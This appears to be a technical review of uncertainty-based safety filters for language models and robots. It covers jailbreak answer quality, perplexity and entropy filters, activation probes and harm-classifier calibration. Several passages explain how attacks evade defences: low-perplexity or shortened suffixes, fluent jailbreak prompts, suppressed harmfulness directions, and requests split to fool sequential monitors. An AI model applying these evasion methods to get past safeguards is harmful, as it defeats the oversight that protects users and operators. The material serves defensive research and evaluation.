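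An adversary who knows that a filter withholds uncertain answers can also aim for confident ones.

### How accurate the answers are

It is hard to measure how likely a harmful answer is to be correct, because checking an answer about weapons, for example, takes expertise. Published success rates for jailbreaks help little. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluations lacked criteria specific to each request, which led to misleading conclusions about how well the attacks worked.

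Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, took answers containing real criminal knowledge, replaced all the facts with false ones and kept the malicious tone. Language models then judged whether each answer was a successful jailbreak, using five published sets of judging instructions. In 13 of the 20 combinations of model and instructions, the judge still counted at least 80% of the altered answers as successful. A success rate from such a judge is therefore weak evidence of whether the answers would work.

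Souly and colleagues' 2024 evaluator scores a refusal 0 and any other answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. Of 37 jailbreak methods, only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. But an attacker who picked the best method for each prompt would have averaged at least 0.95 on each of the three models tested. These scores are an imperfect guide to harm because a convincing answer can be wrong.

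Yan and colleagues tested knowledge more directly, without jailbreaks. They used manuals and underground forums to write questions about drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud, then gave the questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models. Each multiple-choice question had four options and appeared three times, with the options reordered each time. The models answered correctly all three times on 48% to 58% of the questions, and at least once on 82% to 84%.

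Guessing could explain most of the difference, though Yan and colleagues interpret the higher figures as a sign of considerable latent knowledge. A model that guessed every time would be right at least once on 58% of the questions. A model that knew 52% of the answers and guessed the rest would be right every time on about 53% of the questions and at least once on about 80%, close to the actual results.

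The three attempts also work as a crude consistency check, although Yan and colleagues did not use them as one. A filter that withheld an answer whenever the attempts disagreed would pass the answers to all the questions that the models reliably got right, about half the total, and withhold the answers to the quarter to a third that they got right only sometimes. As in the invented example, the filter would remove the answers least useful to a criminal.

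However, choosing the right option is easier than writing instructions. On open-ended questions, the models' answers included only 17% to 28% of the expected keywords. That may understate what they knew, since a correct answer can use other words. But they also got only 62% to 67% of true-or-false questions right, which suggests their knowledge of crime was patchy. A stronger model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 67% to 70% of the multiple-choice questions in each field correctly all three times, so current models would probably score higher than the four main ones.

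Another approach is to fact-check answers that earlier researchers labelled as successful jailbreaks. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) used a language model with web search to check whether each step of an answer was accurate and whether the steps were in a workable order. The table shows how many answers passed.

| Dataset | Labelled successful | Valid after checking | Share invalid |
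|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 35% |

About three quarters of the 245 answers passed, which supports the claim that harmful answers are often correct. But passing only required a score above 0.25 on a scale where 0.25 meant "minimally actionable", and the check mostly covered what an answer included rather than what it left out.

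The check also missed many errors. Wu and colleagues ran it on 154 answers from models that had chosen to answer inaccurately instead of refusing. It still counted 42% as successful jailbreaks, compared with 57% to 96% for five other evaluation methods. Nobody separately verified that each answer was wrong, but the test suggests that three quarters is an overestimate.

### When complying makes the answer worse

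The best argument for using uncertainty against misuse starts from the finding that jailbreaks can damage a model's answers. Souly and colleagues applied their 37 jailbreak methods to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o, and to forbidden prompts for a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Neither model needed a jailbreak to answer, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak itself. The methods best at getting other models to comply tended to reduce answer quality.

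Mei, Liu and colleagues argue in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that many apparent safety breaches may be hallucinations. If a jailbreak leaves a model uncertain, its sampled answers may disagree, and an entropy cutoff could catch them.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of accuracy on questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about biology or mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

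tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

A fall from 80% to 60% is therefore a tax of 25%. The tax was as high as 92% in mathematics, but almost zero for some methods. A method's success at getting answers did not predict its tax, and the tax was no lower for larger models.

Before any jailbreak, the three Llama 3.1 models correctly answered 70% to 83% of the biology questions in WMDP, a set of questions that approximate hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) states that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A high score removes this reason to think a model could not help, but it does not show that the model could.

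Newer models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Opus lost only 2% under the strongest jailbreak against deployed classifiers.

This contradicts the finding by Nikolić and colleagues that more capable models do not have a lower jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues used more recent models, and most of their jailbreaks came from experienced testers instead of academic papers. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Their figures are therefore the better guide to misuse of current models, although they studied only one family of models and used harmless questions in place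 of harmful ones.

A general loss of accuracy doesn't make an uncertainty filter more useful. If complying lowered every chance in the invented example by a third, the expected damage would fall from 5.9 to about 3.9, but withholding the less certain half of the answers would still leave 75% of that damage. Uncertainty helps more if complying spoils some answers and leaves others intact, because a cutoff could then pick out the spoiled ones. The filter would then catch mostly low-quality harmful answers, since the intact ones would pass.

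Catching bad answers can still be worthwhile. Wu and colleagues note that a model should refuse some requests regardless of accuracy, such as requests for sexual material involving children or routes to making chemical weapons. Even a wrong answer to such a request breaks the policy. The benefit depends on the model being unsure when its answer is bad, which none of these studies of answer quality measured. The reversed ranking in Tomani and colleagues' base model showed that complying does not always raise uncertainty.

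The loss in performance also depends on the type of task. Across the models Zhu and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly need recall, and by 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training. Uncertainty may therefore catch more failed attempts at long, complicated tasks than wrong answers about dangerous facts.

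### Information about harm inside the model

A model can comply confidently even when its internal activations clearly indicate that the request is harmful. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, Chrabaszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) found that even ordinary language models recognise unsafe prompts but may still give unsafe responses. A small classifier using only the activations at the prompt's last token could detect malicious prompts with few false alarms.

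In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the prompt, a few formatting tokens later. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would answer or refuse, so harmful requests that it would answer were close to harmless ones that it would answer.

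Zhao and colleagues then altered the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Moving the activations in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving them in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No". The first result is stronger evidence that the two directions differ, because "No" could also be the start of a refusal, so the refusal direction might produce that word whatever the model's assessment of harm.

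Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a detector. In a Qwen2 model, it caught 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, while the harm classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. A trained classifier can therefore also miss harm that is detectable in the answering model's activations.

Entropy and negative log-likelihood reflect a model's internal information about harmfulness only if that information changes the output probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to every token of a soup recipe and of an equally long poison recipe. The two answers have the same negative log-likelihood, even if the activations that produced them differ sharply between the harmful and harmless requests.

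*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that simple probes could identify harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything, even when it then complied. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues built a harm detector from several internal layers without changing the model. Like the activation-based jailbreak detectors, these methods learn from labelled examples, so they are closer to harm classifiers than to uncertainty scores.

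Attackers may be able to hide the internal signal too. *HARC* (2026) confirms that harmfulness and refusal have separable directions, but finds that jailbreaks work by suppressing these directions before the model starts its answer. A detector that relies on the harmfulness direction could miss the attack, even though harmfulness is much closer to policy violation than confidence is.

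## Unfamiliar inputs as a warning sign

A filter can also look for uncertainty in the input instead of the answer, and treat a prompt as suspect if it is unlike the model's training text. A language model is well suited to detecting such prompts because it can assign a probability to every token it reads as well as every token it writes. Because the filter doesn't need an answer, it can stop a prompt before the model acts on it.

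### Perplexity filters

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of t tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. The three-token answer in the first section averaged 0.34 nats per token, so its perplexity is 1.4. A perplexity of 1,000 means the typical token had a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

The first perplexity filters for jailbreaks, in 2023, were a response to GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to a harmful request. GCG searches for any string that makes the model comply, readable or not, and usually produces a jumble of punctuation and word fragments. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 GCG prompts and calculated their perplexity with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and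 all scored above 200 except some that still had the attack's starting string of exclamation marks.

Alon and Kamfonas compared the attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Most prompts in standard English had much lower perplexity, but some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. These tended to be very short, whereas a GCG prompt is long because it contains a whole request plus a suffix. A small classifier trained on both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set. It caught none of the 23 jailbreak prompts written by people, which had perplexities similar to ordinary text.

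Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used a simple threshold instead. They set it at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter stopped at least 99% of the GCG attacks on each of five models. Because of how the threshold was set, it also passed every AdvBench request. That is reasonable for a detector of strange suffixes, since the answering model can still refuse a plainly worded request, but the filter does not separate forbidden requests from permitted ones.

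Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens average 3 nats and 20 suffix tokens average 9. The whole prompt then averages 4.2 nats, a perplexity of about 67, while the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which divides the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

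Jain and colleagues then changed the attack to optimise for low perplexity as well. The new suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack worked barely better than no attack. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate to 52% and the share passing the windowed filter to 32%. They concluded that the optimisers then available struggled to find text that was both fluent and effective.

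### Attacks in fluent text

Later optimisers were better at evading perplexity filters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that the BEAST attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts. Perplexity also varied so much between texts that any threshold would have produced many errors. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a perplexity filter against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

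*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for a change in entropy partway through the prompt instead of a high average. The detector computes the model's entropy over the next token at each position. It uses the operator's fixed system prompt as the baseline for that model and expresses each later entropy as a number of standard units above or below it. It then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero.

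The detector responds to a sustained rise in surprise rather than to one surprising word. Suppose five tokens score 0.5, −1, 1, 1.5 and 2. The running total, which cannot fall below zero, goes from 0.5 to 0, then to 1, 2.5 and 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the detector raises an alarm at the fifth token and places the start of the suffix at the third, just after the total last returned to zero.

On Llama 2 7B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for plain perplexity. Perplexity scored so low partly because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of three fluent attacks. Still, the comparison shows that the sequence of entropies can help detect a suffix when the average does not.

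The trace comes from the suffix, not the harmful request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that malicious requests without a suffix have about the same entropies as normal ones. They propose using the detector as a gate that decides which prompts go to Llama Guard, the harm classifier. In their test, on mostly harmless prompts, the gate saved 17% to 22% of the calls without reducing detection quality. But prompts with low scores skip the harm classifier, and a plainly worded request for a weapon could easily be one of them.

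### Harmless text that looks strange

On average across five models, Jain and colleagues' filters flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions with the plain threshold and 9% with the windowed one. For Vicuna, the rates were 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues considered blocking one in ten harmless requests untenable.

A single typing error can be enough. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences:

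| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Alon and Kamfonas found that the best single threshold for their data was about 1,000. That threshold would block the third sentence and pass the first two, which have opposite meanings.

Alon and Kamfonas found high scores among short prompts that contained program code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. Google gives a similar warning about code, web addresses and mathematics. False alarms therefore fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone who writes in a language that was rare in the model's training data could lose many more answers than someone who makes an occasional typing error. Written dialect might have the same effect as misspelling, though none of these studies measured it.

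The score also depends on which model calculates it. GPT-2's training data was mostly English web pages, so a model trained on broader data would give many of these prompts a lower perplexity. That would reduce the false alarms but wouldn't help the filter detect fluent requests for something forbidden.

### Entropy trends in the middle layers

A model's intermediate layers may provide a better signal. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally produces probabilities for the next token only after the last one. The logit lens converts the activations of an earlier layer into probabilities in the same way, which gives a rough prediction of the next token. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) computed the entropy of this prediction at every position in a prompt, at eight layers in each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma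 7B.

They then summarised each sequence of entropies in several ways. Some measures, such as the mean, describe the level of entropy, and others describe its trend. One trend measure, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is downward and a prompt's entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down, so the score is 0.75.

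The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues). Nikolenko and colleagues compared them first with two sets of ordinary harmless prompts, then with a set of harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that were written to resemble harmful ones. The table gives the mean AUROC of monotonicity at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Model | Entropy trend in harmful prompts | Against ordinary harmless prompts | Against harmless look-alikes |
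|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Falling | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | Falling | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | Rising | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The first set of results would be good for a detector with no trained classifier. The second is worse than guessing, because the harmless look-alikes tended to score higher than the harmful prompts. For Llama, the AUROC fell to 0.09 when the harmful prompts came from StrongREJECT. A filter based on this score would block a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, one of the look-alikes, sooner than most of the harmful prompts.

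Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal captures how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful. They call the collapse a diagnostic result because most requests to a deployed assistant are routine. That is true, but a filter's hardest decisions concern sensitive requests that are not routine, and the signal fails on those.

Mislabelling explains only part of the collapse. One look-alike prompt labelled harmless asks for an email requesting a user's login credentials, which many services would forbid. Many such prompts would make the harmful and harmless groups harder to tell apart and move the AUROC towards 0.5, but mislabelling alone would not normally push it well below that.

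The high scores on ordinary prompts may also come from simple differences between the prompts, such as length or topic. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with measures of these differences to future work. Collections of harmful test prompts tend to have a distinctive style, so a score could separate them from everyday conversation without detecting harm. Predictable refusals may explain the earlier results on answers, but they are an unlikely cause here because the Llama and Gemma versions were base models that had not been trained to refuse.

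The opposite trend in Gemma is also a practical problem. The method has no classifier to train, but an operator still needs labelled prompts to find which direction indicates harm in each model. An operator who developed the rule on Llama and applied it unchanged to Gemma would get an AUROC of about 0.24 instead of 0.76. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that further training a model could also change the direction.

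Other measures had similar weaknesses. Mean entropy depended heavily on the model, with AUROCs of 0.67 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.62 for Gemma on one pair of datasets. Kendall's τ, which measures the trend over all pairs of positions, was more consistent, at 0.75 to 0.80 against ordinary prompts, but fell to between 0.32 and 0.42 against the look-alikes.

### An audit of defences on the input

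Most jailbreak prompts shared online are ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences against 100 such prompts, most of them from public sources, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Each defence assumes that an attack has some recognisable form. The table shows four of these defences.

| Defence | Assumption about attacks | Result |
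|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The text is improbable | No alarms in 3,000 trials, of which 346 ended in a successful jailbreak |
| Erase-and-Check, which deletes the end of a prompt and checks the rest | The part that disarms the model is at the end | The same success rate for attackers, 13.2%, whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% |
| SmoothLLM, which alters random characters in several copies and takes a majority vote | Small changes break the attack | Attackers succeeded 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% without a defence |
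| Sequential monitor, which tracks harm scores over a conversation | The scores rise as an attack unfolds | No alarm in 88% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks |

The 3,000 perplexity trials provide less evidence than they appear to, because they reuse the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds. Pratap and colleagues also define the attacks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, so the filter's failure to catch them follows partly from the definition. The result is still useful to operators because such prompts are easy to find and worked on some of the models.

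Small differences between the defences are weak evidence that one works better than another. Attackers succeeded against Gemma 4 in 5% of trials with the perplexity filter and in none without a defence, although the filter never flagged an input. The increase in successful attacks on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, is harder to dismiss. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the altered characters kept the meaning of the attack but changed the wording that the model had learned to refuse.

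The sequential monitor used the same kind of running total as Alshaalan and Rodrigues, applied to each turn's harm score. A running total detects a sustained rise efficiently, but the scores often didn't rise that way when an attacker split a request into innocuous-looking questions.

### Robots outside their training data

Robotics researchers also use the term "safety filter" for a component that checks each action a robot is about to take and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Some of these filters treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe, and the case for doing so is stronger in robotics than for text.

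A robot that works from camera images may use a world model, a neural network that compresses the images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers would change after a given action. A classifier then predicts whether the resulting state is a failure, such as a collapsed tower of blocks. Both predictions can be unreliable outside the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car whose world model had no data on entering a forbidden area. Given a series of actions that led into the area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car continue.

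Their method, UNISafe, adds a check on the world model in four steps:

1. Several networks learn to predict the next state from the same data.
2. The filter measures how much they disagree, which corresponds to the epistemic term in the first section's split of entropy. Here, a version of that term has an exact formula.
3. A conformal method uses held-out recordings of familiar behaviour to set a cutoff that few familiar actions exceed.
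4. The filter treats any predicted step above the cutoff as a failure, along with the failures it has learned to recognise. It learns which actions still leave a way to avoid both, and takes control before the robot runs out of them.

In one test, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones, so unfamiliarity was a good substitute for examples of failure. But when Seo and colleagues raised the cutoff for unfamiliarity by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

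The result was less favourable in a harder simulated task, where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
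| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Filtering on unfamiliarity alone worked about as well as filtering on known failures alone, and combining them prevented more failures. So even in a setting that suits the idea, uncertainty worked best when added to a learned judgement of harm. The combination also overrode far more actions, 38% instead of 7%. Using total uncertainty, which includes ordinary randomness in how the blocks move, led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

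Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it again with UNISafe than with a filter that ignored uncertainty. They do not claim that the filter prevents every failure. A world model can be wrong about familiar situations, and the method assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it.

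### Hazards the robot cannot detect

A situation can look entirely familiar and still be dangerous if the sensors miss the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm had to keep wax in a pan on a hotplate from exceeding 72°C. An ordinary camera shows the wax melting but not its temperature. A filter that used only this camera failed to lift the pan in 85% of 20 trials, while one with an infrared camera lifted it every time.

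The infrared images were needed mainly in training. A third filter used only the ordinary camera in the test, but its world model had learned to predict infrared images as well. It also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary because it still could not detect how hot the wax was.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether one was about to happen. For more than half of the actions that caused a spill, the camera-only world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

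Kim and colleagues then used a conformal method and 50 recorded spills to choose a cutoff for each model, so that the filter would allow about 12% of the actions that lead to a spill. The camera-only filter had to stop any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the cutoff with touch was 24%. For each row, the table gives the share of 50 trials in which the filter let the robot pour.

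| Bottle | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe, but it could not supply the information the camera lacked. The camera-only filter stopped 82% of the harmless pours, almost the same as its rate for the full bottle. Similarly, a text filter calibrated on a score unrelated to harm could meet a target for missed violations only by blocking most acceptable requests.

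A more recent comparison suggests that safety labels help here too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested three calibrated filters on a robot that had to avoid an obstacle visible only to its camera. All three missed hazards at about the same rate, but the filter that learned its internal representation from safety labels alone refused about half as many safe actions as the other two, one of which used a world model trained without those labels.

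### Why the rule suits robots better

The earlier rule for blocking explains much of the difference. With the same penalties as before, 50 for passing a harmful input and 1 for blocking a safe one, blocking is better when the chance of harm is above about 2%. If 5 in 1,000 unusual prompts to a chatbot break its policy, passing them all gives a total penalty of 250 and blocking them all gives 995. If 200 in 1,000 unfamiliar movements next to a tower of blocks would topple it, passing them all gives 10,000 and blocking them all gives 800. These rates are invented, but the contrast is plausible. Most strange prompts are code, typing errors or rare languages, whereas a large share of the untried ways to move a block may bring the tower down.

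The harm from a wrong block also differs between systems. A robot that backs away from a tower may lose a few seconds and can try again, while a chatbot's user gets no answer. If a wrong block were given a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%, and acting on the chatbot's unusual prompts would be worthwhile even though only 0.5% of them are harmful. This supports Jain and colleagues' suggestion to check high-perplexity prompts further instead of blocking them. For robots, the threshold can rise instead, because pausing is not always safe. In the wax experiment, leaving the pan where it was caused the harm.

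The remaining difference is that people who write jailbreak prompts can make them fluent, by hand or with an optimiser, whereas nobody arranges the blocks to look familiar. A filter's past performance is therefore a poor guide to its future performance. Suppose a perplexity filter flags 1,000 prompts a day and 30 of them are GCG attacks. That 3% is enough to justify blocking all 1,000 under the original weighting of missed attacks against wrongly blocked prompts. If the attackers switch to fluent prompts, the filter will still flag the 970 harmless prompts but no attacks. The operator would then have reason to remove the filter, but doing so might let the unreadable GCG attacks work again.

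## The harm classifier's own uncertainty and when to escalate

A harm classifier's uncertainty is at least about the right question, whether the content breaks the policy. When its score is close to 0.5, the obvious response is to escalate the decision to a slower and more expensive judge, such as a larger model or a person. How much this helps depends on why the classifier is unsure, how reliable its scores are, and how many of its mistakes have scores near 0.5.

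### What a score of 0.5 can mean

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in a toxic-comment classifier. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty arises when raters understand a comment or the guidelines differently. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from content missing from the training data, such as new slang or unusual misspellings.

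If half of all raters consider a joke to be harassment, 0.5 is the correct prediction, and more training examples won't change it. An unfamiliar slang term for a drug may also get 0.5, even though everyone who knows the term would label it the same way. Comparing several separately trained classifiers can distinguish the two cases. Suppose ten classifiers all give the joke 0.5, while five give the slang 0.05 and five give it 0.95. The average p is 0.5 in both cases, so the uncertainty score that Kivlichan and colleagues use, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for both. But the variance of the ten predictions is 0 for the joke and about 0.20 for the slang. Most of the uncertainty about the slang is therefore disagreement among the classifiers, which more training could remove.

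Uncertainty caused by a vague policy is harder to classify. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let language models that moderate online content answer that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy did not settle the case. They call the uncertainty aleatoric when evidence is lacking and epistemic when the policy is unclear. Kivlichan and colleagues instead count different readings of the guidelines as data uncertainty, which they describe as irreducible. Both views are defensible, because more ratings will not settle what a vague rule means, but the operator can settle it by rewriting the rule.

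The practical question is what to do next, and the answer differs by cause:

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree about the content | A joke that some people find threatening | Trained raters split | Ask several people, or keep the probability and decide by cost |
| The policy is vague | A rule against "extreme diets" and a question about a three-day fast | Raters apply the same rule differently | Rewrite the rule and relabel the examples |
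| The content is unfamiliar | New slang for a drug | Separately trained classifiers disagree | Ask someone who knows the term, then add examples to the training data |
| Evidence is missing | A video clip without its transcript | The verdict changes with more context | Get the context |

A single reviewer can settle what the slang means, but the verdict on the joke depends mostly on who reviews it. Recording one reviewer's verdict on the joke as the truth would make the training data overstate how certain people are.

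Disputed labels also affect tests of harm classifiers. Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), combined seven safety datasets and had two language models relabel a sample. On 25 items from the Aegis dataset, the models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but with the dataset's own labels at only 0.68 and 0.61. Twenty-five items are too few for a precise figure, but some of a classifier's "errors" on Aegis may be disputes about the policy. From another dataset, which rates toxicity from 1 to 5, Hu dropped every statement rated 3. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases on which a classifier ought to be unsure.

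### How well calibrated harm classifiers are

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen verdict, so a harm score of 0.03 is a "safe" verdict with 97% confidence. Suppose a classifier averages 97% confidence on one group of 800 verdicts and gets 85% of them right, and averages 65% confidence on another group of 200 and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.6 percentage points.

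*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the first broad study of how well harm classifiers are calibrated. It covers nine classifiers and twelve benchmarks. The table gives the calibration errors for five of the nine classifiers.

| Harm classifier | Prompts, average | Prompts, lowest to highest | Responses, average |
|---|---|---|---|
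| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% to 68.1% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 7.6% to 33.4% | 24.0% |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0% | 8.2% to 59.4% | 19.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% to 33.8% | 18.8% |
| MD-Judge | not tested | not tested | 11.4% |

WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for prompts and MD-Judge the lowest for responses. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. The main problem was overconfidence. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, well above the classifiers' accuracy. The range within each row may matter more to an operator than the average, because a classifier's calibration error can be 9% on one kind of traffic and 68% on another.

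Calibration was worse on prompts from jailbreak attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN than on the responses to them. WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% on these prompts despite an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged content that is harmful, with recall, the share of harmful content that the classifier flags.) At that F1 score, at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can never add more to the calibration error than the error rate. If both figures cover the same prompts, most of the calibration error must therefore come from WildGuard being much too unsure about attacks that it correctly flagged. An operator who escalated uncertain cases would then review many prompts unnecessarily, which is a milder problem than confidently missing attacks.

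Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 to 49.4% on responses from Solar. Some of these sets of responses were small, but an operator who replaces the answering model should still remeasure the classifier's calibration.

Some of the classifier's confidence depended largely on the prompt rather than the response under review. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single blank space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank a 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one. When a model refuses a forbidden request, a classifier with this weakness may be unsure whether the refusal is safe, or may even block it.

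### Correcting the scores

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that require no retraining. Temperature scaling, which section four described for token probabilities, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant. Contextual calibration measures the classifier's bias on an empty input and removes it. For example, Llama Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe and a 24.5% probability of being unsafe. If a real prompt gets 60% and 40%, contextual calibration divides 0.60 by 0.755 and 0.40 by 0.245, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The prompt's probability of being safe falls to 33%, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. Batch calibration is similar but estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs.

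None of them solved the problem. Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for five of six classifiers but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it raised MD-Judge's error from 11.4% to 33.3%. Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine classifiers on responses, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

Hu got much larger gains from temperature scaling than Liu and colleagues did. The study tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 200 items from each dataset, half of them harmful. The models' average confidence was 94%, but their average accuracy was only 74%. Temperature scaling cut their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with Mistral 7B's falling from 19.8% to 3.5%. The most likely reason for the larger gains is the data used to choose the temperature. Hu chose it using half of the pooled items and tested on the other half,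 whereas Liu and colleagues chose it using one small dataset and applied it to all the others. An operator with labelled examples from its own service is closer to Hu's situation, at least until the traffic changes.

The correction can be large. Mistral's best temperature was 5.7, which changes a harm score of 99% to 69% and a score of 1% to 31%. With the earlier 2% blocking threshold, a filter would pass an output with a raw score of 1% but block it after the correction.

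Hu's datasets were also balanced, while harmful content is rare in most services. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, and it scores an output at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of a service's outputs are harmful and nothing else differs, the odds become 9 to 99, and the probability of harm is about 8%. Blocking may still be right, but an operator who reads the score as 90% will greatly underestimate how many blocks are mistakes.

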